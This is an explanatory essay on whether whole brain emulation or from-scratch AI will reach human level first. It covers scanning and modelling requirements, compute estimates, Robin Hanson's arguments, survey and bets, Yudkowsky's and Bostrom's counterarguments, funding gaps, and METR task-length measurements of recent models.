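# Whether human-level brain emulation or from-scratch AI will come first, and how the two might combine

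## The two routes and what it means to come first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and write a program that reproduces its parts and their interactions. The program should then behave much as the original brain did. Engineers building from-scratch AI seek the same abilities without copying a brain, by designing learning algorithms and training them on data, as they do for today's large language models. Either route might lead to a human-level machine, one able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about which route will get there first, and some expect the two to merge before either is complete.

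### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when the signals add up to enough, fires a spike, which is a brief electrical pulse that runs along the cell's output fibre, the axon. The pulse affects other neurons at synapses, the junctions between cells, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in how strongly they pass on signals, and their strengths change with activity. Learning and memory depend on the rules that govern these changes, called plasticity rules.

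A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, joined by some 170 trillion synapses according to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Even a perfect connectome could not be run by itself, because it leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change. The memo compares a scan to the stored weights of an artificial neural network, which can't be run without the rules for computing with them.

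### From a brain to a running program

The standard outline of the work comes from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap based on that workshop, names scanning, translation and simulation as the three capabilities that an emulation needs.

To scan a brain, technicians chemically preserve its fine structure, cut it into extremely thin sections, and image every section under a microscope. The process destroys the brain. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

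Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates quantities such as the strength of each connection. This produces a database of parts. Modellers then add rules for how each part's state changes from one moment to the next.

In the simulation step, a computer applies those rules repeatedly. The brain model also needs a body and surroundings, because people cut off from sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. One program simulates the body, turning the model's motor signals into movement and sending sensory signals back, and another simulates the surroundings. A robot body could replace both programs. Some learned motor skills may be stored in the spinal cord, outside the scanned brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think a generic spinal cord might adapt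 to the emulation, but the adjustment could take months of subjective time, like rehabilitation after an injury.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adds a step before the scan, in which researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. Modellers need these recordings to set the values that anatomy doesn't determine and to check whether the finished model behaves like the brain it copies.

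Sandberg and Bostrom propose that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. A complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules that govern them would be enough, and intelligence would emerge when the program ran. The whole plan rests on this hypothesis, which distinguishes emulation from other ways of building a mind. They concede that researchers need some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

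### How fine the copy must be

Proposals for brain emulation leave out atomic detail, which is practical only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that large-scale events do not depend on the details of much smaller ones. Computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits without simulating its electrons. Turbulent fluids lack it, and predicting their large eddies requires simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked scale separation at every usable scale.

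They list eleven levels at which one might model a brain, adapting a scheme by workshop participant John Fiala. For most of these levels, they estimate the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | no estimate |
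| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Single neurons that spike, with changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | The above, plus proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
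| 9 | The above, plus where those complexes sit in the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate |

Each figure is the product of three guesses: how many things the computer must track, how many operations each one takes per time step, and how many steps fit into a second. At level 5 the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ compartments (short segments of neurons), a thousand operations for each, and ten thousand steps a second, which gives 10²² operations a second. The inputs printed for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. Sandberg and Bostrom call the estimates "quite debatable". A tenfold error is as large as the step from level 6 to level 7, but small beside the ten-thousandfold step from level 4 to 5 and the thousandfold step from 5 to 6.

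In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Later accounts, such as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, take their range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second from that result. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Fiala held that capturing what is specific to one individual's brain required at least level 4, and that a full account of the brain's computation probably required level 6 or finer.

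The finer levels, further down the table, require more computing power and more data, but the data are simple, such as the positions and types of molecules. Emulations at coarser levels run on modest hardware but require modellers to know what a piece of brain tissue computes. At level 1, modellers have to understand so much that the project becomes ordinary AI research.

### What separates an emulation from an imitation

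Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it reproduces only a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those results. They put this formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state and gives the same output, within a tolerance, for the same input. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with a state of the original. No model of a brain could meet this standard for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller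 than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then follow a course that the original brain might have taken.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

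The 2008 and 2025 definitions of emulation use different criteria. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) grade an emulation mainly by what it does when it runs. A generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, while an individual emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) define a "minimal brain emulation" by a checklist of the model's internal properties, such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the original's neurons, and they measure how faithfully the model behaves separately. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that their minimum does not seem to require any plasticity. A model could therefore meet the 2025 definition while being unable to learn, which would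 make it a poor candidate for human-level intelligence. The 2008 criteria are more useful for judging which route comes first.

### From-scratch AI, brain-inspired AI and emulation

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes three main paths to a machine at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. In the "de novo" path, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. In whole brain emulation, researchers scan the brain of a particular person and run the resulting model. The "neuromorphic" path falls between these two, with researchers studying the brain and borrowing certain key features of its architecture.

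The first path is from-scratch AI and the second is brain-inspired AI. Large language models belong to the first. Engineers call their inner workings neural networks because the units loosely resemble neurons, but the wiring and connection strengths come from design and training, not from measurements of a brain. In Eth's account, brain-inspired AI and emulation both draw on neuroscience. Brain-inspired AI requires understanding general principles but can tolerate gaps, which engineers may fill with their own algorithms. Emulation requires less of that understanding and much more detailed knowledge of the brain.

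People care which comes first because it affects what kind of non-biological mind will first think at human level and how far anyone could trust it. Eth argues that an emulated person would retain compassion and other human values, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already have some idea how to screen human minds for antisocial tendencies. With from-scratch AI, engineers would have to specify human values or find a way to teach them. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eth considers brain-inspired AI more dangerous than either emulation or from-scratch AI, because it would be as messy as a brain but lack the brain's safeguards. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation would be mostly aligned with human values, but warns that research would first produce partial emulations with no such guarantee. The 2026 memo is even more sceptical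 and finds it far from obvious that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI systems.

### What "first" could mean

"First" can mean the first to be demonstrated or the first to have an economic effect. The forecasting site Metaculus uses demonstration in its question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, which doesn't require either technology to be affordable. The question resolves as "yes" if someone creates a viable emulated human, one that functions, lasts and stays sane, before any other digital system equals or surpasses people in most or all core cognitive abilities.

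As Eth summarises it, the analysis in economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated workers, begins when renting an emulation generally costs less than paying a human for the same labour. That could be years after the first emulation is demonstrated. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at up to about five times human speed. At that price, emulation could be demonstrated before human-level from-scratch AI without affecting the labour market. From-scratch AI can affect the labour market before it reaches human level, since companies can sell a system that does a few kinds of work well long before it matches people at nearly everything.

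Speed also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a living brain if computing power is the bottleneck. A laboratory with a machine that could just run a level 4 model in real time, at 10¹⁸ operations a second, might find that it needed level 5. By the roadmap's figures, the emulation would then run ten thousand times slower than real time. One day of its experience would take about 27 years, so it could hardly hold a conversation.

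Duration raises a similar problem. According to the 2026 memo, expert timelines for human emulation generally refer to running a brain for a few seconds. The memo also distinguishes "frozen" emulations, whose synapses never change, from those that can learn. A frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

Which route comes first can depend on whether the emulation must be of a particular person. Suppose a laboratory combines scans from several donors into a generic emulation that thinks and learns as well as a typical adult, has nobody's memories, and costs far more to run than any salary. Two years later, a company trains a from-scratch system that does nearly all intellectual work cheaply. Five years after that, a second laboratory emulates one particular woman, who remembers her life. By the roadmap's criterion for a generic emulation,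 emulation came first by two years. Eth, however, defines whole brain emulation as the copy of a particular human and places the simulation of a generic brain somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation, so by his definition from-scratch AI came first by five years. From-scratch AI also came first by Hanson's threshold, because it was the first of the three systems to undercut human wages. The Metaculus wording is "an emulated human", and it is unclear whether a composite of several donors would count.

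## The case that emulation comes first

The best-known advocate of this view is Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research before he became an economist. He grants that emulating a brain will be hard, but he thinks designing a mind is probably harder, and that people can copy a mind while understanding much less about it.

### Copying a mind without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects computers to match a brain's raw processing power at some point. If writing an intelligent program is among the hardest design problems people ever face, programmers may still not know how to do it by then. But neuroscientists may have learned to model the brain's small parts, and engineers could then use these computers to run a copy of a whole brain. Hanson calls such a copy an "upload" in this essay and an "em" in later work.

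The parts could be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, as long as each has a limited number of internal states and ways of interacting with its neighbours. If researchers have a "good enough" model of each part and assemble the models in the pattern of a particular brain, the program should respond to the world much as the original person did. As in Sandberg and Bostrom's later roadmap, nobody needs to know how the parts together produce intelligence.

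Hanson compares brain emulation to porting software, which means moving an old program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. AI researchers are trying to write a new program that does the same job, so they need to understand the job.

The comparison holds only if good enough models of the brain's parts exist. Hanson argues that they should, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. He admits that the models "may be hard to find". His stability claim should be read narrowly, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Only the person's general behaviour has to survive small errors, because Hanson doesn't ask for a copy that reproduces every detail.

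In *The Age of Em*, Hanson names requirements close to those in the roadmap: powerful computers, detailed scans and a model of each type of brain cell. Each technology has a stated goal, so observers can follow its progress. From-scratch AI has no such list, because nobody knows how many insights it still lacks. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that if progress comes in many small steps and researchers don't know how many remain, they have no good reason to believe they are five years from the end rather than halfway there.

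Of the three technologies, computing power is the easiest to track, but the amount required is uncertain. For one calculation in the 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second. Sandberg and Bostrom later estimated 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons, a thousand times higher, and 10²² for a model with ion channels, ten million times higher. If computing power doubled every two years, those differences would add about 20 and 46 years to the wait. Scanning also has clear measures, such as resolution and the volume of tissue imaged. Cell models are much harder to track, which leaves the remaining distance to emulation partly unknown too. Researchers can test a model of one neuron against recordings from that neuron, but they won't know whether its errors matter until they run a whole brain.

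### Why anyone would pay for a copy

Emulation also needs funding, and Hanson expects large investments as soon as emulations can pay for themselves. Without human-level AI, human labour stays valuable, so an emulated person could earn a salary. Even with crude artificial eyes and fingers, early emulations could write novels or do mathematics. Owners could also copy a trained worker immediately, without raising and educating a child.

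This incentive depends on from-scratch AI staying behind. If a company could buy a cheap AI system to draft contracts, it would have no reason to pay for an emulated lawyer, and the market for emulations would shrink with each job that AI took over. Hanson replies that AI tools short of human level mostly make people more productive, so demand for human minds remains high. That is true of tools that still need a person to direct them, but not of systems that replace the person. Hanson himself suggested in 1994 that existing hardware might already be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

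In a later post, Hanson gave a second reason to copy. Some systems, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, have accumulated a vast number of small adaptations to their surroundings. Redesigning such a system from scratch takes an enormous amount of work, so people usually adapt the old one or carry its details over to a new setting. The human mind is among the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to its quirks. Hanson therefore expects artificial minds that copy all this detail to outcompete minds whose designers have to reinvent it.

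Large language models weaken this second argument, because they learn much human detail from text. Text is a poor way to copy an individual, since a diary doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct its writer's brain state. But employers mostly need what workers have in common, such as a language, knowledge of the law and the habits of a profession. Text records much of this, and a company can train a model on it without scanning anyone.

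### The survey of AI researchers

Hanson's evidence that from-scratch AI is far away comes largely from an informal survey. *AI Progress Estimate* describes how he returned in 2012 to a conference on probability in AI, the area he had worked in two decades earlier. He guessed that in 20 years the area had come 5 to 10 percent of the way from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017 he put the same question to researchers he met at talks, conferences and private workshops. He asked them to judge each field as it had been defined 20 years earlier, so that nobody could pick an area in hindsight for its success.

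AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers. The last column below adds a simple extrapolation. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it will take 20/f years in total, with 20/f − 20 years remaining.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | none | 180–380 |
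| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | none | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | not given | 0 |
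| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster | 180 |
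| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

From the first answers, Hanson concluded that human-level AI (HLAI) was "at least a century" away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated from the full set of answers and found a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5 percent progress over 20 years, given in 2012, produces the same figure, because it implies 400 years in total, 28 of which had passed by 2020.

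Hanson's sample is small and not random. He asked about 15 people he happened to meet, all with at least 20 years in their field. AI Impacts compared their answers with those of 107 machine learning researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016. The larger group's answers implied a median of only 36 years from 2020. When AI Impacts showed Hanson the difference, he suggested counting only the 2016 respondents who also had at least 20 years in their field. Their median was 142 years, but there were only eight of them. The median for the 69 researchers with less than ten years in their field was 24 years.

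This pattern could be a reason to trust the veterans, who have watched the field for longer and may be less excited by the latest results. It could also mean that most of the progress was recent, so that a veteran's average includes many slow early years while a newcomer's covers only the fast ones. The 2016 answers somewhat support the second explanation, since 67 percent of respondents said their subfield was speeding up. Of the nine people in Hanson's survey who gave a view on pace, four said the same.

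The estimate depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years, or a quarter of a percent a year. It would need another 380 years at that pace, but only about 48 if the pace doubled every ten years from then on. Hanson's method gives no way to choose between these futures, because it measures only the total progress over the last 20 years, not how the pace changed during them.

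The percentages are also unreliable, since respondents had to estimate the full distance to a goal that nobody had reached. Cardie and Kautz both judged progress in language, but at a constant pace, her answer puts human-level ability in 2093 and his in 2196. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, people discover more of what human-level ability involves as AI masters the tasks they first had in mind. If so, the respondents underestimated the full distance and overestimated the fraction covered, which would make Hanson's forecast too short.

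The more damaging weakness is the assumption that subfields advance separately. AI Impacts states this assumption openly, taking human-level AI to arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. Large language models then acquired broad ability in translation, question answering, programming and much else from one general training method, without the separate centuries of work that the survey implied. Their success shows that one advance can improve many subfields at once, which an extrapolation from separate subfields leaves out, although human-level AI could still be far off.

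### What Hanson has said since

Hanson still thinks emulation could come first, though he now says so more cautiously. In 1994 he called it "rather likely". As of 2024, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he still believed that emulations would arrive before other cheap forms of human-level AI. In an interview ten years after his book, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said that emulation was "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but gave it "a substantial chance" of being the first at human level.

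In the same interview he gave reasons for writing a book about emulation that don't require it to be likely. He said the range of possible AI systems is vast, even now that large language models exist, because nobody knows what those models will become. Emulations are easier to analyse, he said, because people already know a great deal about human minds. He added that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1 percent chance deserves one of them. *The Age of Em* assumes that emulation comes first and works out what would follow, so its detail is not evidence that emulation will come first.

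Hanson's doubts about the economic importance of recent AI appear in the published outline of a long interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to its headings, chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of how AI will perform in the economy, and computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. If both claims are right, a language model can improve enormously on tests while the share of human work that machines do rises only slowly. This is a better defence than the survey, because Hanson can accept the models' abilities and dispute only how quickly those abilities replace workers. It also means that his position depends on defining "first" by economic effect rather than by demonstration.

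The outline also mentions full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. Hanson explains more fully in Info-Tech's interview why he fears a long delay. He argues that humans owe law, trade and technology to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's behaviour and successful practices spread. Tools and business methods can improve within a culture because individuals and firms can experiment with them. But the norms that hold a whole culture together can improve only when many cultures compete and those with harmful norms shrink.

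Hanson says that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each, and that today it has a few very large ones. Technology improves faster in large cultures, but selection among so few is weak, and the conditions they must adapt to change quickly. He expects their shared norms to drift away from what keeps a civilisation going. Our civilisation would then peak, decline and give way to very different ones. He thinks emulation will still happen eventually, though perhaps much later than he had hoped.

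Even if correct, this theory does not support the claim that emulation comes first. A long decline would delay any technology still unfinished when it began. If from-scratch AI needs a few more decades and emulation needs longer, the decline could begin after AI is finished and stop only emulation. If it began before either was finished, the order would become uncertain again.

### Two bets on the order

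Hanson has also made an even-odds bet on his view with Joshua Fox, and has published the terms. The bet will be settled when non-biological minds at or above human level first routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Fox pays if emulation-based systems control more of the non-biological minds' computing power than other systems do, and Hanson pays if they control less. The stake is whatever $3,000, invested in a stock index fund when they made the bet, is worth by then.

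They will classify a doubtful case by whether it is closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to general algorithms of the kind that appeared in AI journals when they made the bet. They agreed to cancel the bet if its terms stop making sense, for example because nobody can tell whether the winning systems derive from emulations.

Hanson and the forecaster Matthew Barnett have a bet on whether emulations will come before from-scratch AGI (artificial general intelligence). The bet is triggered if labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls to 10 percent. The forecasting question *In what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?* gives the rate for 2024 as 62.5 percent, so more than four in five participants would have to leave the labour force to trigger the bet.

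Because of its trigger, the bet tests which technology replaces human workers. An emulation that ran for an hour in a laboratory, at great expense, would not change the participation rate. Neither would a from-scratch system that matched people on every intellectual test if employers, customers or laws kept people in their jobs. The bet could therefore stay open for years after researchers agreed on which route reached human level first.

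Barnett put the question to Metaculus users in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. The combined forecast of 71 people gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning. Forecasters gave him a 1 percent chance of winning another bet listed on the same page, that OpenAI's GPT language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. These figures measure opinion, but the second bet also bears on Hanson's judgement because it rested on the same expectation that language models would have little economic effect.

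### Emulation as a hedge

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has long worked towards brain emulation, makes an argument that doesn't require from-scratch AI to be centuries away. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) builds on a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI will either succeed this decade or face a long wait.

Aschenbrenner measures progress by effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. He estimates that it will grow about ten-billion-fold over the decade, whereas chips improved 10- to 30-fold per decade in the best years of Moore's law. Much of the growth comes from gains that developers can make only once. Spending on a single computing cluster can rise to $100 billion or $1 trillion, but after that it can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers can specialise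 their chips for AI and use less precise arithmetic, but they will have used up most of those gains by the end of the decade. Algorithms should also improve more slowly once most of the available talent is working on them.

Aschenbrenner uses this to argue that human-level AI will probably arrive soon. Koene considers what happens if clusters costing up to a trillion dollars fail to produce it. Further scaling would then probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work, so progress would depend on new ideas about algorithms, some of which might have to come from the brain. He thinks anyone who wants insurance against that outcome should work on emulation now.

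Koene argues that the insurance should be emulation rather than neuroscience in general. Different brain regions use different algorithms, and he thinks that together they achieve things no single algorithm could, however much computing power it had. Researchers who study one region at a time may miss this. He also wants models built from detailed scans of particular pieces of brain tissue, so that researchers can trace a thought process through its circuits from beginning to end. Such models would show what causes a behaviour, whereas much current work finds only correlations.

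The argument is modest and doesn't depend on Hanson's survey. A hedge can be worthwhile even if the bad outcome is unlikely, though Koene doesn't estimate how likely a stall is. He expected it to be clear within a few years of 2024 whether AI would stall. A stall wouldn't be enough to make emulation come first, because AI engineers could use an insight from the brain long before anyone had finished copying one. But it would leave the world with enormous computing clusters and no program that thinks as well as a person, which is close to the situation Hanson imagined in 1994. Emulation could benefit from that situation only if scanning and cell models were ready.

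## The case that from-scratch AI comes first

Many AI researchers expect people to build a thinking machine from scratch well before anyone can copy a brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this order in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. Late that year he debated the future of AI with Hanson in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Nick Bostrom weighed both routes in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might exceed human intelligence.

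### The comparison with flight

In his chapter, Yudkowsky compares building AI from scratch to building a jumbo jet, and emulation to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers. He grants that the jet is hard to build but expects it to be "easier to build a 747 from scratch", because anyone who could re-engineer a bird on that scale would already have to understand flight.

Yudkowsky argued against a demanding version of emulation, in which researchers scan a person neuron by neuron and then make the copy far more intelligent than any human. Two of his arguments concern only the upgrade, so they don't count against an emulation that merely matches a person. Researchers would need to understand the brain's high-level functions to improve them, and the altered mind might go insane, because brains evolved to work within narrow limits.

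His other two arguments do bear on which route reaches human level first. One is that a faithful copy has to reproduce every biological accident that affects thought, so it needs much more computing power than the thinking itself requires. AI engineers can skip those accidents. The other is that anyone who can scan a whole brain finely enough will already have spent years looking at detailed images of neural circuits, and may have learned enough from them to build an AI by other means.

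The argument from computing power has weakened since 2008. Yudkowsky thought that scanning would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which would also provide desktop computers more powerful than all human brains combined. Researchers have instead mapped small brains with electron microscopes, while AI companies have filled data centres with conventional chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. That is expensive, but large AI companies could already afford it. The lack of a scan and cell models now limits emulation more than computing power does.

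Bostrom used the flight comparison more cautiously. He wrote that birds proved heavier-than-air flight was possible, but that the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings. He left open whether machine intelligence would be like flight or like fire, which people first mastered by copying natural fires.

Flight is also a narrower goal than human-level intelligence. An aeroplane that crosses an ocean is a success even though it can't land on a twig. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* points out that aircraft remain far behind birds and insects in energy efficiency and manoeuvrability. Building an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do is more like building one aircraft that can do nearly everything birds can. From-scratch AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still miss that target because it does other work badly.

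Aircraft designers could also study lift directly, by testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Yudkowsky expected AI to need a similar understanding, and wrote that intelligence would have to stop being a mystery before anyone could build it. But the developers of large language models cannot explain in detail how their models do what they do. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning, the method behind these models, generalised faster and earlier than his arguments to Hanson had implied. He may still be right that from-scratch AI will come first, even though he was wrong about how it would advance. The success of training also weakens Hanson's case, because copying a brain is no longer the only known way to get complex mental abilities without understanding them.

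### Experiments in software and in tissue

Developers train a model by repeatedly giving it an example, measuring the error in its answer, calculating how each connection strength contributed to that error, and changing all the strengths slightly to reduce the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, is a far more efficient search than evolution, which produced human brains.

Bostrom considered whether engineers could create intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary and discussion of his chapter, reports that he thought this would require too much computation to be feasible for a century. One participant put Bostrom's estimate at 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a year, and suggested ways to reduce it. Natural selection uses little information from each organism beyond how well it survived and reproduced, whereas gradient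 descent computes a correction for every connection at once. The participant thought this could reduce the computation by a factor of ten billion. Testing each candidate in an hour instead of over a lifetime might reduce it by another factor of 100,000.

Together these reductions would cut the estimate to between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ operations a second for a year. A single modern AI chip can manage the lower figure, but all the chips in the world together can't manage the upper one. This range is too wide to predict when AI will arrive, but it shows how much a better search method could matter. Another participant objected that the hard part is designing tasks that reward general intelligence, and that the estimate left out the computation needed to run them. Developers of language models later found that one task, predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, teaches many skills at once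 and takes little computation to run.

Engineers can finish a small software experiment in hours and run thousands of them before they pay for a large training run. Emulation researchers who grow neurons in a dish have to wait one to three months for them to mature. The most detailed measurements of a cell's molecules kill the cell, so each cell gives only one reading. Scanning also destroys the brain, so if researchers learn afterward that they should have stained for another chemical marker, they have to start again with a new brain. Imaging a single mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about four years, according to the 2026 memo.

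The difference in speed is smaller for some parts of the work. The largest AI training runs take months and are too expensive for developers to repeat freely. Emulation also involves a lot of software, such as programs that trace neurons through images, which AI is improving quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods have cut error rates in automated proofreading about tenfold. But the tissue takes as long as before to grow, preserve and stain.

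### People and money

A company can sell an AI model that only answers customers' emails and spend the income on building a better one. Almost nobody would pay to use an unfinished emulation. One member of the reading group compared emulation to stealing a technology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools bring the thief closer, but they provide none of the technology until the lock opens. Brain maps and circuit models are useful in medical research and attract public money for that reason, so the comparison is slightly too pessimistic, but that money is small compared with what AI companies earn from customers.

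OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is more than ten thousand times the spending specifically on emulation, which the 2026 memo puts in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

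Brain emulation also has far fewer researchers than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on it in 2025, though they say the number is hard to determine, while thousands of published authors answered a single survey of AI researchers. That survey is one of the main sources for *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

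These comparisons overstate the imbalance somewhat. Much of the AI investment pays for serving existing customers, and emulation researchers benefit from general neuroscience and from AI companies' tools. Investors also prefer a technology that earns money along the way, even if its final goal is harder to reach, so the spending doesn't prove that AI is the easier problem. But such a large lead in money and staff helps AI come first even if the two problems are equally hard.

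Leading AI researchers showed little interest in emulation well before the current boom. Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to the reading group's summary, none of the respondents among the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, while 46 percent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The most cited authors had built their careers on other methods, so their answers may partly reflect what they knew best. The question also wasn't about which approach would succeed first.

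### What AI had achieved by October 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. They then fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the model's success rate on this curve is 50%.

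| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), lowering the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

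The Mythos value is only a lower bound. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough tasks that it fails, and METR has too few long tasks. A much better model might therefore get nearly the same result, so researchers can no longer use the horizon to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

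The increase up to that point is good evidence that models can carry out longer tasks than before, but weaker evidence about whole jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is and learn from colleagues whether the result was good.

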